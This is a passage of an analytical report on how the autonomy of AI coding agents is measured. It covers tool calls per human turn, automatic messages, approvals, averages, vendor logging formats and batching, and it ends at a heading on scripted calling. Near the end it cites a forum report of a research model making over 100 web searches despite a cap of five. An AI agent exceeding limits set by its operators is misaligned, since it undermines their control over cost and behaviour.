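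Code inspection is cheap and avoids the danger of running an unfamiliar agent, and its results don't depend on how many calls the agent makes. But it covers only what the developer built, so it can't distinguish a user who approves every command from one who lets the same coding agent run without approval. Cihon and colleagues also note that an agent may consult the user while its many subagents work without human input.

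Their method doesn't fully resolve the question of granularity, either. They ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs approval after every mouse click. They suggest that the answer may depend on what kinds of actions need approval, which a simple setting for human input doesn't specify.

### Estimating the work itself

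The most direct way to address the two-factor problem is to estimate the amount of work. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tried this on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026 (METR, 2026). One language model was told to summarize what the agent did in each transcript at a high level rather than call by call. Another then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful output.

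The estimate leaves out abandoned work, setting up agents, and fixing trivial bugs that the agent introduced. If the agent in the hypothetical bug fix had made a typo and then made four more calls to correct it, the count would have risen from 8 to 12, but the estimate should have stayed the same. METR wanted to know how much time the agents saved, but dividing the estimated hours by the number of user turns would also give a rough value for the first factor.

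The estimate would be rough, partly because it would count failed work as zero. Someone who hands over a week-long project that comes to nothing has still delegated a lot. METR also had only 34 human estimates to compare with the model's, which were on average within a factor of two or three of them, usually on the high side. An error of that size could hide a doubling in a single session. Averaged over thousands of sessions, the estimates could still reveal a trend if the model kept overestimating to about the same degree.

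*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) also uses people as the reference point. It defines an agent's autonomy by how complex a task the agent can reliably complete without help, where complexity is the number of steps a person would expect when planning the task, so an agent can't raise its rating by taking unnecessary steps. But this measures what an agent can do, which may be much more than people allow it to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so researchers should measure the two separately.

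### The reply from the count's defenders

Defenders of the count can accept the two-factor equation and point out that the alternatives have similar problems. Duration depends on the model's speed and includes waiting time, so an agent that waits three hours for a test process appears more autonomous even if it makes hardly any calls. Interruption rates depend on the length of turns, and code inspection leaves out the user. Token counts aren't much better, since in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another.

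Several measures together can narrow down the explanation. In its June 2026 study, Anthropic presents the count as a complement to the earlier data on duration and approvals, and compares it with a classifier that identifies who made the decisions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that research on delegation "does not require a single autonomy score". It recommends keeping the harness fixed when comparing models, and the model fixed when crediting an improvement to the harness.

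Suppose a team's calls per turn double in six months. If an estimate like METR's also doubles, people have probably delegated more per message. If the estimate stays flat, the agent probably needs more calls for the same work. A rise in auto-approve would show that supervision had changed too, which the other two figures don't measure.

Combining measures works best when they have different weaknesses. An inefficient agent makes more tool calls and usually takes longer, so a rise in both call count and duration is little better evidence of delegation than a rise in one. Agreement between the call count and a measure based on the content of the session is more convincing.

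Adding the measures into one score loses this advantage. *Intelligence Impact Quotient (IIQ)* (2026), a framework for measuring how much an organization gains from AI, combines steps and time as follows:

autonomy mass = a × steps without user intervention + b × hours of active running

The weights a and b set how much each part counts. The framework adds up the results for a given period, giving less weight to repeats of the same workflow, and takes a logarithm so that very long runs don't dominate. If an hour counts as much as 20 steps, an agent that takes 100 steps in one hour gets the same autonomy mass as one that takes 20 steps in five hours (100 + 20 = 20 + 100). If steps and hours were reported separately, a reader could see that the second agent was much slower and ask why.

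## What ends a turn, and which average is reported

The number of tool calls per turn depends on what counts as a human message, because that sets the denominator. Two analysts who count tool calls the same way in the same logs can still get results that differ several-fold if they define human messages differently.

### Messages that no person wrote

In *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often the harness, rather than a person, writes the messages labeled "user". They used 252,557 sessions from Claude Code and OpenClaw, an agent that people use mostly for communication, scheduling and other personal or office work. People wrote 74.8% of these messages in Claude Code but only 30.8% in OpenClaw. The harness generated the rest, including system reminders, instructions for particular skills, and "heartbeats", which prompt the agent on a schedule.

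The first four rows below are the averages that Min and colleagues report. The last three divide the tool calls by each possible denominator.

| Average per session | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 52.4 | 22.2 |
| Model responses | 23.7 | 13.4 |
| Inputs labeled "user" | 7.8 | 10.7 |
| Inputs written by people | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Calls per model response | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Calls per input | 6.7 | 2.1 |
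| Calls per human-written input | 9.0 | 6.7 |

Claude Code makes over three times as many tool calls per turn as OpenClaw if every input counts as a turn, but about a third more if only human-written inputs count. Most of the apparent difference therefore comes from counting automatic messages as turns.

Leaving out the automatic messages creates a different problem, because the calls that follow them still have to be assigned to a turn. Suppose a person asks an agent to watch an inbox and leaves for the day. A heartbeat arrives every half hour, and the agent makes one call to check for mail. After 24 hours, the log shows one run of 48 calls if heartbeats are left out, or 48 runs of one call if they count as turns. The single long run correctly reflects that nobody stepped in, but it also suggests a long chain of work that didn't happen. Reporting the calls that follow heartbeats separately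 would avoid both problems. Calls that follow a reminder inserted in the middle of a job are simpler to assign, since the agent is still working on the person's last request.

Identifying the automatic messages takes some care. Before sorting prompts by topic, Baumann and colleagues removed notices that the user had interrupted, calls to skills, and messages with tags marking them as inserted by the system. One of these tags marks messages from a "teammate", presumably another agent. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) separates "human-typed" messages from the rest. A check of a random sample of 100 of them from its most advanced user found no obvious mistakes, so the error rate for that user is probably below about 3%. The check would not have found human messages that METR had wrongly left out.

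### Turns within turns

The second row of the table, model responses, is close to what Anthropic's developer kit calls a turn. In the kit's example of repairing failing tests, Anthropic counts four turns, three with tool calls and a final one with only text. The agent makes five calls, so the average is 1.25 calls per turn by the kit's definition and 5 per user turn.

Developers can limit the number of turns, but only turns with tool calls count toward the limit. With a limit of two, the agent in the example would run the tests and read two files, then stop before editing anything. The same documentation also uses "turn" in the larger sense. If a person's message is still waiting when the agent reaches the limit, Claude Code "starts a new turn for the message", and the count of smaller turns restarts.

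Some logs have no usable record of turns. Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026) studied four Microsoft 365 applications in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* and defined a turn as one user request plus the complete response. They could compute model calls per turn for only two of the applications: 9.38 for Deep Research, which searches company data to answer a question, and 2.49 for Enterprise Chat. These figures count model calls, so they aren't comparable with counts of tool calls. The third application's turn counter was empty, and the fourth, a coding agent, logged tool use and other session events instead of model calls. The median session with the coding agent contained 10 tool calls, which could mean one request followed by ten calls or ten requests followed by one call each.

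### Approvals and refusals

Even when researchers agree on which messages people wrote, people can affect a run without writing a message, most often by approving a tool call.

When a person decides whether to allow a command, the log may show only a slow tool call. For 253,391 Codex calls, Zhu and colleagues could compare the total time from the model's request to the result with the time the tool spent running. The difference was 0.13 seconds at the median but 10 seconds at the 99th percentile. They suspect that the long delays come partly from shell commands waiting for human or automatic approval.

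A refusal doesn't end the run either. In Anthropic's kit, the model receives the refusal as a tool result and typically tries another approach or reports that it couldn't proceed. A person could therefore refuse three commands in a row, changing the agent's course each time, and the run would continue. It might get longer, because the agent makes new calls to replace the refused ones.

An analyst could instead treat each approval as ending one stretch of independent action and starting another. In the hypothetical date bug fix, the agent makes eight calls: a search, three reads, a test run, two edits and another test run. Counted this way, the three permission modes give different results.

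| Permission mode | Approvals | Longest run between messages | Longest stretch between human acts | Average stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 4 | 8 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Accepts edits | 2 | 8 | 4 | 2.7 |
| Auto | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In manual mode, the agent makes its first four calls freely, then needs approval for each of the other four. That gives five stretches of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 calls. Counting the calls between approvals reflects how closely the person supervised the work, which the ordinary count does not. However, it requires a log of approvals, and it treats a careful review and an absent-minded click the same.

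Anthropic reports that its employees' average longest run was 21.2 calls made "without need for human intervention", but doesn't say whether approving a call counts as intervening. It also describes the measure as the maximum number of consecutive tool calls per transcript, which suggests that only messages break a run. In early 2026, Claude Code's default settings still required manual approval. If the same was true in 2025, a run of 21 calls could contain many approvals, or none if the employee had turned them off. The rise from 9.8 to 21.2 is therefore evidence that employees typed less often relative to the agent's activity, but not that they checked fewer of its actions.

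### Questions from the agent

An agent can ask a person a question either in an ordinary reply, which ends the turn, or by calling a tool that displays the question and returns the answer as a tool result.

The agent fixing the date bug might read the three files and then ask whether the day should come before the month. If it asks in a reply, the log has two user turns with four calls each, averaging four calls per turn. If it asks through a tool, the log has one user turn with nine calls, including the question itself. The developer reads and answers the same question either way, but the second average is more than twice the first. Each question an agent asks through a tool can therefore make it appear more autonomous.

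The studies differ in how they treat a question from the agent to the user. Anthropic's February 2026 study ends a turn when Claude stops to ask a question. Baumann and colleagues end a turn only when the agent gives its response, so a question asked through a tool falls inside the turn. Zhu and colleagues count the user's delay in answering as time spent on tools, which can add several minutes.

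Whether a question to the user ends a turn has little effect on an overall average if agents rarely ask. The logs that Baumann and colleagues collected contain 8,601 calls to question tools, or 0.4% of all calls. If each had ended a turn, the average would have been about 8.4 calls per turn instead of 8.7. The rule would matter more for an agent that asks something in every job.

Plans raise a similar issue. In Claude Code, the agent calls a specific tool when it has finished planning and is ready to start work. This tool accounts for only 0.1% of all calls, but it was the last call in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. Baumann and colleagues infer that people often redirect the agent at this point, before it changes any code. Reading and accepting a plan is an equally important decision, but it presumably doesn't interrupt the run.

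### Messages sent while the agent works

When a user sends a message in the middle of a run, the harness may hold it and deliver it with the next tool result. Zhu and colleagues count the step that follows as started by the tool, not the user, so an analyst who looks for user-initiated steps will miss the message.

Their sessions contain an average of 9.2 requests but only 8.9 user-initiated steps. The difference comes partly from messages sent mid-run and partly from messages that never invoked the model again. The choice of denominator changes the average number of calls by only about 3%, but it can have a much larger effect on a single run. If a developer adds "use the European format" after the 20th of 40 calls, the calls can be counted as either one run of 40 or two runs of 20.

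Neither choice is clearly better. The agent didn't stop or return control, so one could say it made all 40 calls on its own. But the person was evidently watching, and the second half of the work followed a new instruction.

### Interruptions

An interruption ends a run, but it can be counted twice. Claude Code records a notice that the user interrupted the request, and the user then usually types a new instruction. If an analyst counts both as user messages, one interruption creates two turns, the first of which has no tool calls.

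Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupt Claude Code in 4.5% of turns. If their 229,000 prompts include a notice for each interruption, about 10,000 of them are these notices, and removing them would raise the average from 8.7 tool calls per turn to about 9.1.

If someone stops an agent after 12 calls, the log doesn't show how many calls the agent would have made otherwise. In an uninterrupted run, the agent decides when to stop. An average over both kinds of run therefore depends on when people interrupt as well as on when agents stop on their own.

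### The mean and the median

The most detailed published distribution of tool calls per turn comes from logs that Zhu and colleagues collected from 43 developers, covering everyday work between September 2025 and June 2026. Claude Code and Codex save these logs by default. The researchers converted them to a common format with one row per step, then removed the text of messages and tool results before publishing the data. The collection has 4,265 sessions and 432,510 tool calls.

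| Tool calls | Mean | 25th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per request | 10.8 | 0 | 2 | 30 | 113 |
| Per session | 101.4 | 8 | 25 | 176 | 1,438 |

A "request" here means a user turn. At least half of the requests have two tool calls or fewer, so that half contributes at most 1 call to the mean of 10.8. More than 90% of all tool calls therefore come from the other half.

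The median describes a typical turn, in which the agent answers directly or looks up a couple of things. The mean describes how much activity a message produces on average, so it is more useful for estimating costs or total agent activity. If the number of tool calls doubled in the busiest tenth of turns and stayed the same in the rest, the mean would rise substantially and the median wouldn't change, so a company could truthfully report either a sharp increase or no change, depending on which average it used.

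At least a quarter of the requests, but fewer than half, have no tool calls. Leaving them out would also raise the mean, from 10.8 to between 14.4 (10.8 ÷ 0.75) and 21.6 (10.8 ÷ 0.5). Someone studying agents might reasonably exclude them as ordinary chat.

The average also depends on whether each request or each session gets equal weight. Suppose one session has a single request with 30 calls, and another has nine requests with 2 calls each. The average over the ten requests is 4.8, but the average of the two sessions' averages, 30 and 2, is 16. In the collection, at least half of the sessions contain only one request, and no more than a quarter have fewer than 8 calls, so at least a quarter consist of one request with 8 or more calls. Weighting sessions equally would give these long single runs much more influence on the average, and short requests in long conversations less.

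Anthropic's June 2026 study includes a chart of actions per prompt by expertise, which marks the median and the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n values). For runs of 1, 2 and 30 calls, the ordinary mean is 11, the median is 2 and the geometric mean is about 3.9 (the cube root of 60). The study gives about 5 actions for "typical" novice sessions and 12 for expert ones, but elsewhere reports around 10 "on average". These figures may not all be ordinary means, so they can't be assumed to be directly comparable with 10.8.

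Pooling products can also hide large differences between them. Codex accounts for 37% of the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected but 67% of the tool calls. Dividing each product's calls by its user-initiated steps gives roughly 7 for Claude Code and 16 for Codex, so the pooled mean of 10.8 doesn't describe either one very well.

### Why the longest run is longer

Of these summaries, the maximum is the most sensitive to the number of turns. A single roll of a die averages 3.5, but the highest of six rolls averages about 5.6. Similarly, a session with more user turns has more chances to include an unusually long run.

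A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Assume that run lengths follow an exponential distribution with mean m, which means that a run is equally likely to end at any moment, however long it has already lasted. The expected longest of n runs is then:

expected longest run = m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n)

To see why, imagine that all n runs start together. Any of them could end at any moment, so the first ending comes after m/n on average. The remaining runs are no closer to ending than they were at the start, so the next ending takes another m/(n − 1) on average, and so on. Once only one run is left, it takes another m on average. Adding up these waits gives the formula.

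With one turn, the longest run equals the average. With four turns, it is about 2.1 times the average, and with ten turns, about 2.9 times.

This gives a rough way to convert Anthropic's figures for its employees. The number of human turns per transcript isn't a whole number in either month, so each multiplier below lies between the multipliers for the two nearest whole numbers.

| | February 2025 | August 2025 |
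|---|---|---|
| Average longest run | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human turns per transcript | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Multiplier | 2.48 | 2.10 |
| Implied average run (m) | about 4 | about 10 |

On these assumptions, the average run grew by a factor of about 2.5, compared with 2.2 for the longest run. Transcripts in August had fewer turns and so fewer chances to produce a long run. If employees had still sent 6.2 messages per transcript, the longest run would have averaged about 25 calls. Using the maximum therefore overstates the usual run length but probably understates how much it grew.

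The implied averages are only illustrations, because the assumptions don't hold exactly. Real runs vary more than an exponential distribution allows. An exponential distribution with a mean of 10.8 would have a median of 7.5 and a 99th percentile of 50, but Zhu and colleagues found 2 and 113. When a few runs are extremely long, the longest run tends to be even further above the average, so the true values of m could be lower than 4 and 10.

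Differences in the number of turns between transcripts push the estimate the other way. If half of the February transcripts had one turn and half had 11.4, the mean would still be 6.2, but the average multiplier would be about 2.0 and m would be nearly 5. Without the individual transcripts, we can't tell which error is larger.

An average of around 10 would put Anthropic's employees close to the users in other studies.

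Anthropic's own summary does not distinguish the longest run from the average run. It reports that Claude Code used to complete about 10 actions before needing human input and that now "it generally handles around 20", but these figures come from the longest run in each transcript, not from typical runs. In the exponential model with a mean of 10, only about one run in eight reaches 21 calls. The data also don't show that the agent needed human input whenever a run ended, since a run also ends when the agent has finished the job and the person asks for something else.

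### Who is in the average

An average can change because it covers different people. SyFI TraceLab, the project behind the logs of the 43 developers, has since published figures for a larger pool on its website. *How much work does one coding session, and one request, contain?* applies the same measures to 665,453 steps, compared with about 357,000 in the original study.

| Tool calls per request | Mean | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
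|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 10.8 | 2 | 30 | 113 |
| Larger pool | 8.9 | 1 | 23 | 95 |

Every figure fell, but the drop doesn't show that any developer delegated less. If the larger pool contains the original one, the added requests averaged about 7 calls each. They may have come from people who use agents for smaller jobs, or from a different mix of products. SyFI TraceLab doesn't break the change down.

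In a fast-growing product, the average can fall even while every group of users delegates more. Suppose experienced users average 12 calls per turn and newcomers average 5, about what Anthropic found for experts and novices. If the product starts with only experienced users and newcomers grow to send half of all messages, the average drops from 12 to 8.5. If both groups then increase their calls per turn by a fifth, to 14.4 and 6, the average rises only to 10.2, still below the original 12.

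Public collections change in the same way. Between April and September 2026, the one compiled by Baumann and colleagues grew from 205 software projects to 707, and the share of sessions from Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%. About 16% of the sessions come from a single project, the logging tool the researchers used to collect the data. Comparing the two releases would therefore require following the same projects and products. The collection also leaves out many failures, because developers who abandon an agent's work entirely never save the log with their code.

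Unattended use poses a more basic problem because a session started by a schedule or another program may contain no human message, and calculating calls per human message would then require dividing by zero. One could count the original instructions as a message, but a job set up once and run every night for a year would then count as a single turn spread over 365 sessions. This is a practical reason to separate interactive from non-interactive use. Anthropic's June 2026 study covers only interactive sessions, although the company says that non-interactive use is "a substantial share of activity".

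Leaving out unattended sessions can make the average fall when people give agents more independence. For example, suppose a developer sends an agent ten requests a day. Nine take 5 calls each, and the tenth, which updates the project's software components, takes 200, so the average is 24.5 calls per turn. The developer then schedules the update to run unattended overnight. The agent does the same work with less human involvement, but the average for interactive sessions falls to 5.

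## What vendors and researchers count as one call

Companies and researchers differ on what should be logged as a tool call and how much one call can include, although the number of calls seems easier to agree on than the number of human messages because each call has its own log entry. Some entries also record things few people would call actions by the agent, such as waiting.

### Calls, messages and model invocations

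In the hypothetical bug fix, the agent made 8 tool calls in 5 messages. The harness invoked the model 6 times, once for each of those messages and once for the final reply. Published studies variously count tool calls, messages containing them, or model invocations, often under similar names.

Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) count messages in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, a study of whether people can understand what an agent tells them after a long piece of work. They define a "tool-calling turn" as an agent message containing one or more tool calls. In one example, Claude Opus 5 made 41 calls before it replied to a request about answering questions on long documents. It searched for papers 5 times, read 10 papers, ran 22 simulated studies and used files 4 times. The study allowed at most 34 tool-calling turns per request, including 4 after the agent was told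 to reply, so at least one message must have contained more than one call.

Claude Opus 5 took a median of 5 tool-calling turns before replying, and the median across all eight models was 2. A reader who mistook these turns for individual calls could greatly underestimate how much the agents did.

The choice of unit also affects what a finding means. Jiang and colleagues judged 40% of replies unusable after one or two tool-calling turns and 70% after three or more. An agent that started 22 studies in a single message would fall in the one-or-two-turn group, along with an agent that opened one file.

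Counting messages still has some merit as a measure of autonomy, because an agent sees the results of its calls only after it sends the message containing them, and it can then change its plan. An agent that makes 22 calls in separate messages has 22 chances to do so, compared with one if it sends all 22 in a single message.

### OpenAI's records

According to OpenAI's developer reference *Create a model response*, as of September 2026, a model's response is a list of items, and each tool call is one item. A call can go to a built-in tool, such as web search, or to a function that the developer wrote and runs in their own application.

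The amount that fits into one item depends on the tool.

| Tool | What one call can contain |
|---|---|
| Shell | One or more commands, in order |
| Local shell | One command |
| File search | One or more searches |
| Patch | Creating, changing or deleting one file |
| Computer use | One or more clicks, keystrokes, scrolls, screenshots or waits |

Three commands therefore count as one call with the first tool and three with the second, although both tools come from the same company and do much the same thing.

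A response can also contain items that are not calls. The model's reasoning, summaries of overlong conversations, lists of the tools an outside server offers, and requests for a person's approval each have their own item type. Counting every item other than ordinary text will therefore overstate the number of calls.

It is less clear what counts as one call when a model calls tools through a program. With OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, the model writes a short JavaScript program that calls the tools. OpenAI records the program as one item and each call it makes to a developer's function as another, with its own identifier. A program that makes ten such calls produces 11 items, and an analyst could reasonably report 1, 10 or 11 calls. The records for several tools include a field that shows whether the model made the call directly or through a program, so analysts can report the two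 separately.

### Anthropic's records

In Anthropic's kit for building agents, each tool call is a block inside one of the model's messages, and one message can hold several. As of September 2026, the built-in tools include those for working with files, searching, running commands and using the web, as well as tools for starting a subagent, loading a skill, asking the user a question, keeping a task list, and finding other tools to load. Asking the user a question or updating the task list therefore produces a tool call, just as editing a file does.

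The available tools vary by model. Anthropic notes that some models get the task-tracking tools only if the developer asks for them. A team that switches to one of these models could see its calls per turn fall because the agent no longer updates a task list, even though it reads and edits the same files as before.

### A shared standard for telemetry

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, so that monitoring products from different companies can read the same data. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out rules for recording the use of language models. These rules were still under development in April 2026. A span is a record of one operation, and the rules specify one kind of span for an application's request to a model and another for running a tool.

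The naming rules avoid some of the differences between vendors. Requests to Google's Gemini and to an OpenAI model can have different operation names, but a tool execution has the same name whichever model requested it. The rules also separate model invocations from tool use.

However, a tool can run without leaving a span. The developer's own code often runs tools directly, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add records by hand for any that automatic logging misses. Otherwise, the total will omit those calls. A careless setup could also record the same execution twice if the tool is connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking agents to outside services, because separate MCP logging may also trace it.

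The count can also depend on where the tool runs. OpenTelemetry distinguishes functions, which the client application executes, from extensions, which run on the agent's side. A company that logs only what its own software executes could miss all extension calls.

Even a complete set of spans may not be enough to calculate calls per turn. Messages, tool inputs and tool results can contain private information, so the conventions leave them out by default. An analyst would then know that a shell tool ran but not whether it tested the program or waited for something else to finish. It would also be hard to tell which messages a person wrote.

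A May article by Greptime (2026) lists changes to OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI in every release from version 1.37 to version 1.41. An earlier format recorded each message as a separate event, which flooded the logs of long conversations, so the newer format stores the messages together. Version 1.39 added rules for MCP, and version 1.41 split the record for invoking an agent into two kinds. OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing logging software that uses version 1.36 or earlier not to switch by default, so two products can follow different rules at the same time. If the number of log entries changes after a software update, the format may have changed rather than the agent's behavior.

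### What two million calls contain

SWE-chat, a collection of sessions compiled by Baumann and colleagues, shows what a total includes when every logged call counts. Contributing developers install a tool from Entire.io that saves a transcript of each session in the project's public repository and links it to the resulting code. The researchers search GitHub for these projects, extract the calls from the transcripts and filter out data that seems to come from automated bots. The sessions come mainly from eight agents, including Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Cursor.

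By September 2026, the collection had 11.6 million logged events, and about one in six was a tool call. The others included progress updates, tool results and the model's reasoning. The table below combines some of the researchers' categories.

| Kind of call | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | 916,444 | 45.9% |
| Creating and editing files | 325,519 | 16.3% |
| Reading files | 294,394 | 14.7% |
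| Searching files | 167,695 | 8.4% |
| Subagents, task lists and messages to agents | 113,675 | 5.7% |
| MCP tools and the web | 34,306 | 1.7% |
| Searching for tools | 11,144 | 0.6% |
| Questions to the user | 8,601 | 0.4% |
| To-do updates | 7,898 | 0.4% |
| Loading skills | 7,241 | 0.4% |
| Entering or leaving plan mode | 3,574 | 0.2% |
| Other | 106,067 | 5.3% |

Asking the user a question, switching into plan mode and searching for another tool each count as one call, just as editing a file does.

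Tool searches, questions, to-do updates and plan-mode switches are so rare that excluding them would lower the overall average only from about 8.7 calls per prompt to 8.6.

The true number of bookkeeping calls is probably higher, because some are counted in larger categories. The row for subagents and task lists combines calls that start a second agent, which may do hours of work, with calls that tick off an item on a list. "Other" includes calls that control running processes. Leaving out both rows as well would lower the average to 7.6 but would also remove some calls that started real work.

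The shell commands are even more mixed. They include commands that build programs, copy files to other computers and save changes to a project's history, but also `sleep`, which does nothing for a set time, and `cat`, which displays a file. Opening a file with `cat` counts as a shell command, even though doing the same with the agent's reading tool counts as a file read. The table therefore reflects which tools agents chose as well as what they did, and it can't show how many of the two million calls changed anything.

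### Waiting for a command to finish

Waiting accounts for a large share of Codex calls. After starting a command, such as a long series of tests, an agent can use a tool called `write_stdin` to wait for it to finish or to interrupt it. Zhu and colleagues timed 253,391 Codex calls, and about 61,000 of them (24%) were to this tool.

The tool's calls take so long because of its main use. They made up about a quarter of the timed calls but three quarters of the total time. They averaged around 19 seconds each, compared with 2 seconds for calls that started a command. The model also typically writes only around 40 tokens to make one.

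Suppose a set of tests takes two minutes. An agent that starts them and checks every 20 seconds makes seven calls, one to start the tests and six to check on them. If the harness instead keeps the first call open until the tests finish, the agent makes one call. Both agents ran the same tests once, and the only extra decisions the first agent made were to keep waiting.

This could explain part of the difference in these logs between Codex, with roughly 16 calls per user-initiated step, and Claude Code, with roughly 7. If 24% of all Codex calls were for waiting, removing them would lower the Codex figure to about 12 and close a little under half of the gap. That is probably an overestimate, because some `write_stdin` calls interrupt a command instead of waiting for it, and Claude Code presumably makes some waiting calls too.

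Waiting calls are some evidence of autonomy, because an agent that waits for the tests and then acts on the results needs less human attention than one that stops and asks to be told when they finish. But the number of waiting calls depends mostly on how long the command takes and how often the agent checks, so a slower computer could make the same agent look more autonomous.

### Failed calls

A tool call can fail because the service it needs is unavailable or because the agent gave it the wrong input. A measure of work could reasonably exclude failed calls, but doing this consistently from the logs isn't easy.

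In OpenAI's records, a file search, an MCP call or a call that runs Python code can have the status "failed". Calls to the patch and shell tools have no such status. A patch failure appears in a separate item for the result, and the shell tool's output gives either an exit code, a number that shows how the command ended, or a note that time ran out. Dropping every call marked "failed" would therefore remove unsuccessful file searches but keep unsuccessful edits.

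Using exit codes would cause a different problem. In the bug fix, the first test run serves its purpose by showing which dates fail, but the test program would normally return an error code.

Errors can also be overcounted. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, advises developers to pass the error status of a failed tool call up to the larger operation that contains it. This helps people find the source of a problem, but anyone who adds up all the spans with errors will count a single failure at least twice.

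### Refused and repeated calls

When a person refuses a call the model has requested, the tool never runs. Anthropic's kit returns the refusal as a tool result, so the call still has both a request and a result. An OpenTelemetry span describes a tool's execution, so a refused call presumably leaves no tool span. For MCP tools, OpenAI records the approval request and the person's answer as items separate from the call.

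Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder and the person refuses. The agent asks to move the folder instead, and the person agrees, but the move fails because another program is using one of the files. The agent tries again and succeeds. The model has requested three calls, the software has executed two, and one has succeeded. A dashboard could accurately report any of these numbers as "tool calls".

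Refusals can affect GitKraken's Agent Autonomy Score, which uses tool results rather than requests. If rejection messages reach GitKraken as ordinary results, a developer who keeps refusing commands will get a higher score than one whose agent needed fewer attempts.

Whether a retry counts as another call depends on whether the model or the tool starts it. In the example, the model made the second attempt as a new request with a new identifier. If the tool had retried automatically, the log would have shown one call that took a minute longer. The folder would have moved either way, and a developer can switch between the two behaviors by changing a few lines in the tool.

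### A subagent's calls

In Claude Code, an agent starts a subagent with a tool call. If it starts three subagents and each makes 20 calls, the main agent has made 3 calls and the whole system has made 63. Baumann and colleagues found that the agent delegated at least one task to a subagent in 48% of Claude Code sessions, so the choice of whether to count subagents' calls affects a large share of the data.

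The right count depends on what is being measured. Counting all 63 calls shows how much activity one human message set off, but it overstates how long a chain of decisions the agent made without help, because the three subagents may have worked at the same time without seeing each other's results. The longest single chain could be little more than 20 calls.

Records also differ between products. SWE-chat's transcripts include subagents' work only where the product supports it, so the same delegation could add 3 calls to one product's total and 63 to another's. OpenTelemetry has separate operations for invoking an agent and running a tool, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents separately. This makes it possible to report totals with and without a subagent's calls, provided those calls were logged.

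Anthropic lets developers set a spending limit for an agent and counts spending by its subagents toward that limit.

### Limits and prices

Limits on agents also use different units. As of September 2026, OpenAI lets developers cap the number of tool calls in a single response, but the cap counts only calls to built-in tools, not to the developer's own functions. Those functions run outside the model's response, so an agent that uses one needs at least two responses to finish a user turn, and the cap presumably resets with each.

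An agent may exceed the limit set on its tool calls. In an undated post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Max_tool_calls being ignored*, a user describes setting the maximum to 5 for a research model and often seeing more than 100 completed web searches. One user's report doesn't show how common the problem was or whether it persists, but it is a reason to count calls from the log rather than rely on the settings.

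The open-source toolkit Llama Stack has adopted this setting under the same name but with a slightly different meaning. Its limit, which Baig (2025) added in *feat*, explicitly counts calls to built-in and MCP tools together.

| Rule | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's call limit | Calls to built-in tools in one response | September 2026 |
| Llama Stack's call limit | Calls to built-in and MCP tools in one response | November 2025 |
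| Anthropic's turn limit | Rounds in which the model calls tools | September 2026 |
| Jiang and colleagues' limit | Messages with tool calls, per request | October 2026 |
| OpenTelemetry's tool span | Executions of a tool | April 2026 |
| GitKraken's score | Tool results in sessions above a threshold | September 2026 |

A limit of 10 could therefore stop one agent after 10 calls and let another make 50, if the second agent puts five calls in each message.

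The cost of running an agent depends more on model invocations than on tool calls. Zhu and colleagues estimate that rereading stored context at each invocation accounted for 59.5% of the cost in their logs. At list prices, the average step cost $0.11. At that rate, the bug fix would cost about $0.66 with its 6 invocations, or about $0.88 with the 8 it would need if the agent read the files one at a time.

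A company that sells an agent can charge by a unit other than the tool call. Suppose it charges for each "action" and defines looking up an order as one action. The buyer pays the same whether the agent makes one tool call or five. The number of actions billed is then the number of predefined jobs the agent did, which may be closer to the amount of work than the number of logged calls. But two companies' bills are comparable only if they define the jobs in the same way.

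If a vendor charges for each human message, the bill doesn't depend on the number of calls, and people have a reason to put more into each message. A developer who used to send three small requests might combine them into one to save money, which would triple the calls per turn without giving the agent more freedom in how it does each job.

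## How tool size, batching and scripts change the count

The number of calls per turn rises when a developer combines three requests into one message and falls when an agent combines three operations into one call, even if the agent opens the same files, makes the same edits and runs the same tests. How much an agent can combine depends largely on its tools.

### Coarser tools

In the invented bug fix, the agent had separate tools for searching, reading, editing and running commands, so it needed one call to find the relevant files and three more to read them.

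An agent with a command shell can do all of this in one call. It writes a command that searches the project and passes the names of the matching files to a second program, which prints their contents. The model doesn't have to read the names between the two steps.

SWE-agent, a research agent for repairing software, gives the model specialized tools for working with code, while its much smaller relative, mini-SWE-agent, offers only bash, a widely used shell. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Paixão, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent studies found mini-SWE-agent competitive with the harnesses of Claude Code and Codex.

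An agent with coarse tools can still make many calls. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, Codex's three most-used tools were for running a command, waiting for or interrupting one, and applying a patch, while Claude Code's were a shell, a file reader and an editor. Codex still made more than twice as many calls per user-initiated step as Claude Code, partly because its count included calls that waited for commands.

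### Batching

Batching puts several operations of the same kind into one call. For example, an agent can edit two files in one call instead of two by sending a patch, a text that lists the changes to both. This works only if the tool accepts patches that cover several files, and OpenAI's built-in patch tool takes one file per call.

For its tests in a simulated software company, *Is Bash All You Need?* provided both a tool that gets a single file from the code-hosting service GitLab and one that reads several at once. An agent that needs five files could make five calls with the first tool or one call with the second.

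Reading three files in one batched call counts as one tool call, two fewer than reading them with three parallel calls. Both methods use the same number of model invocations.

### Scripted calling

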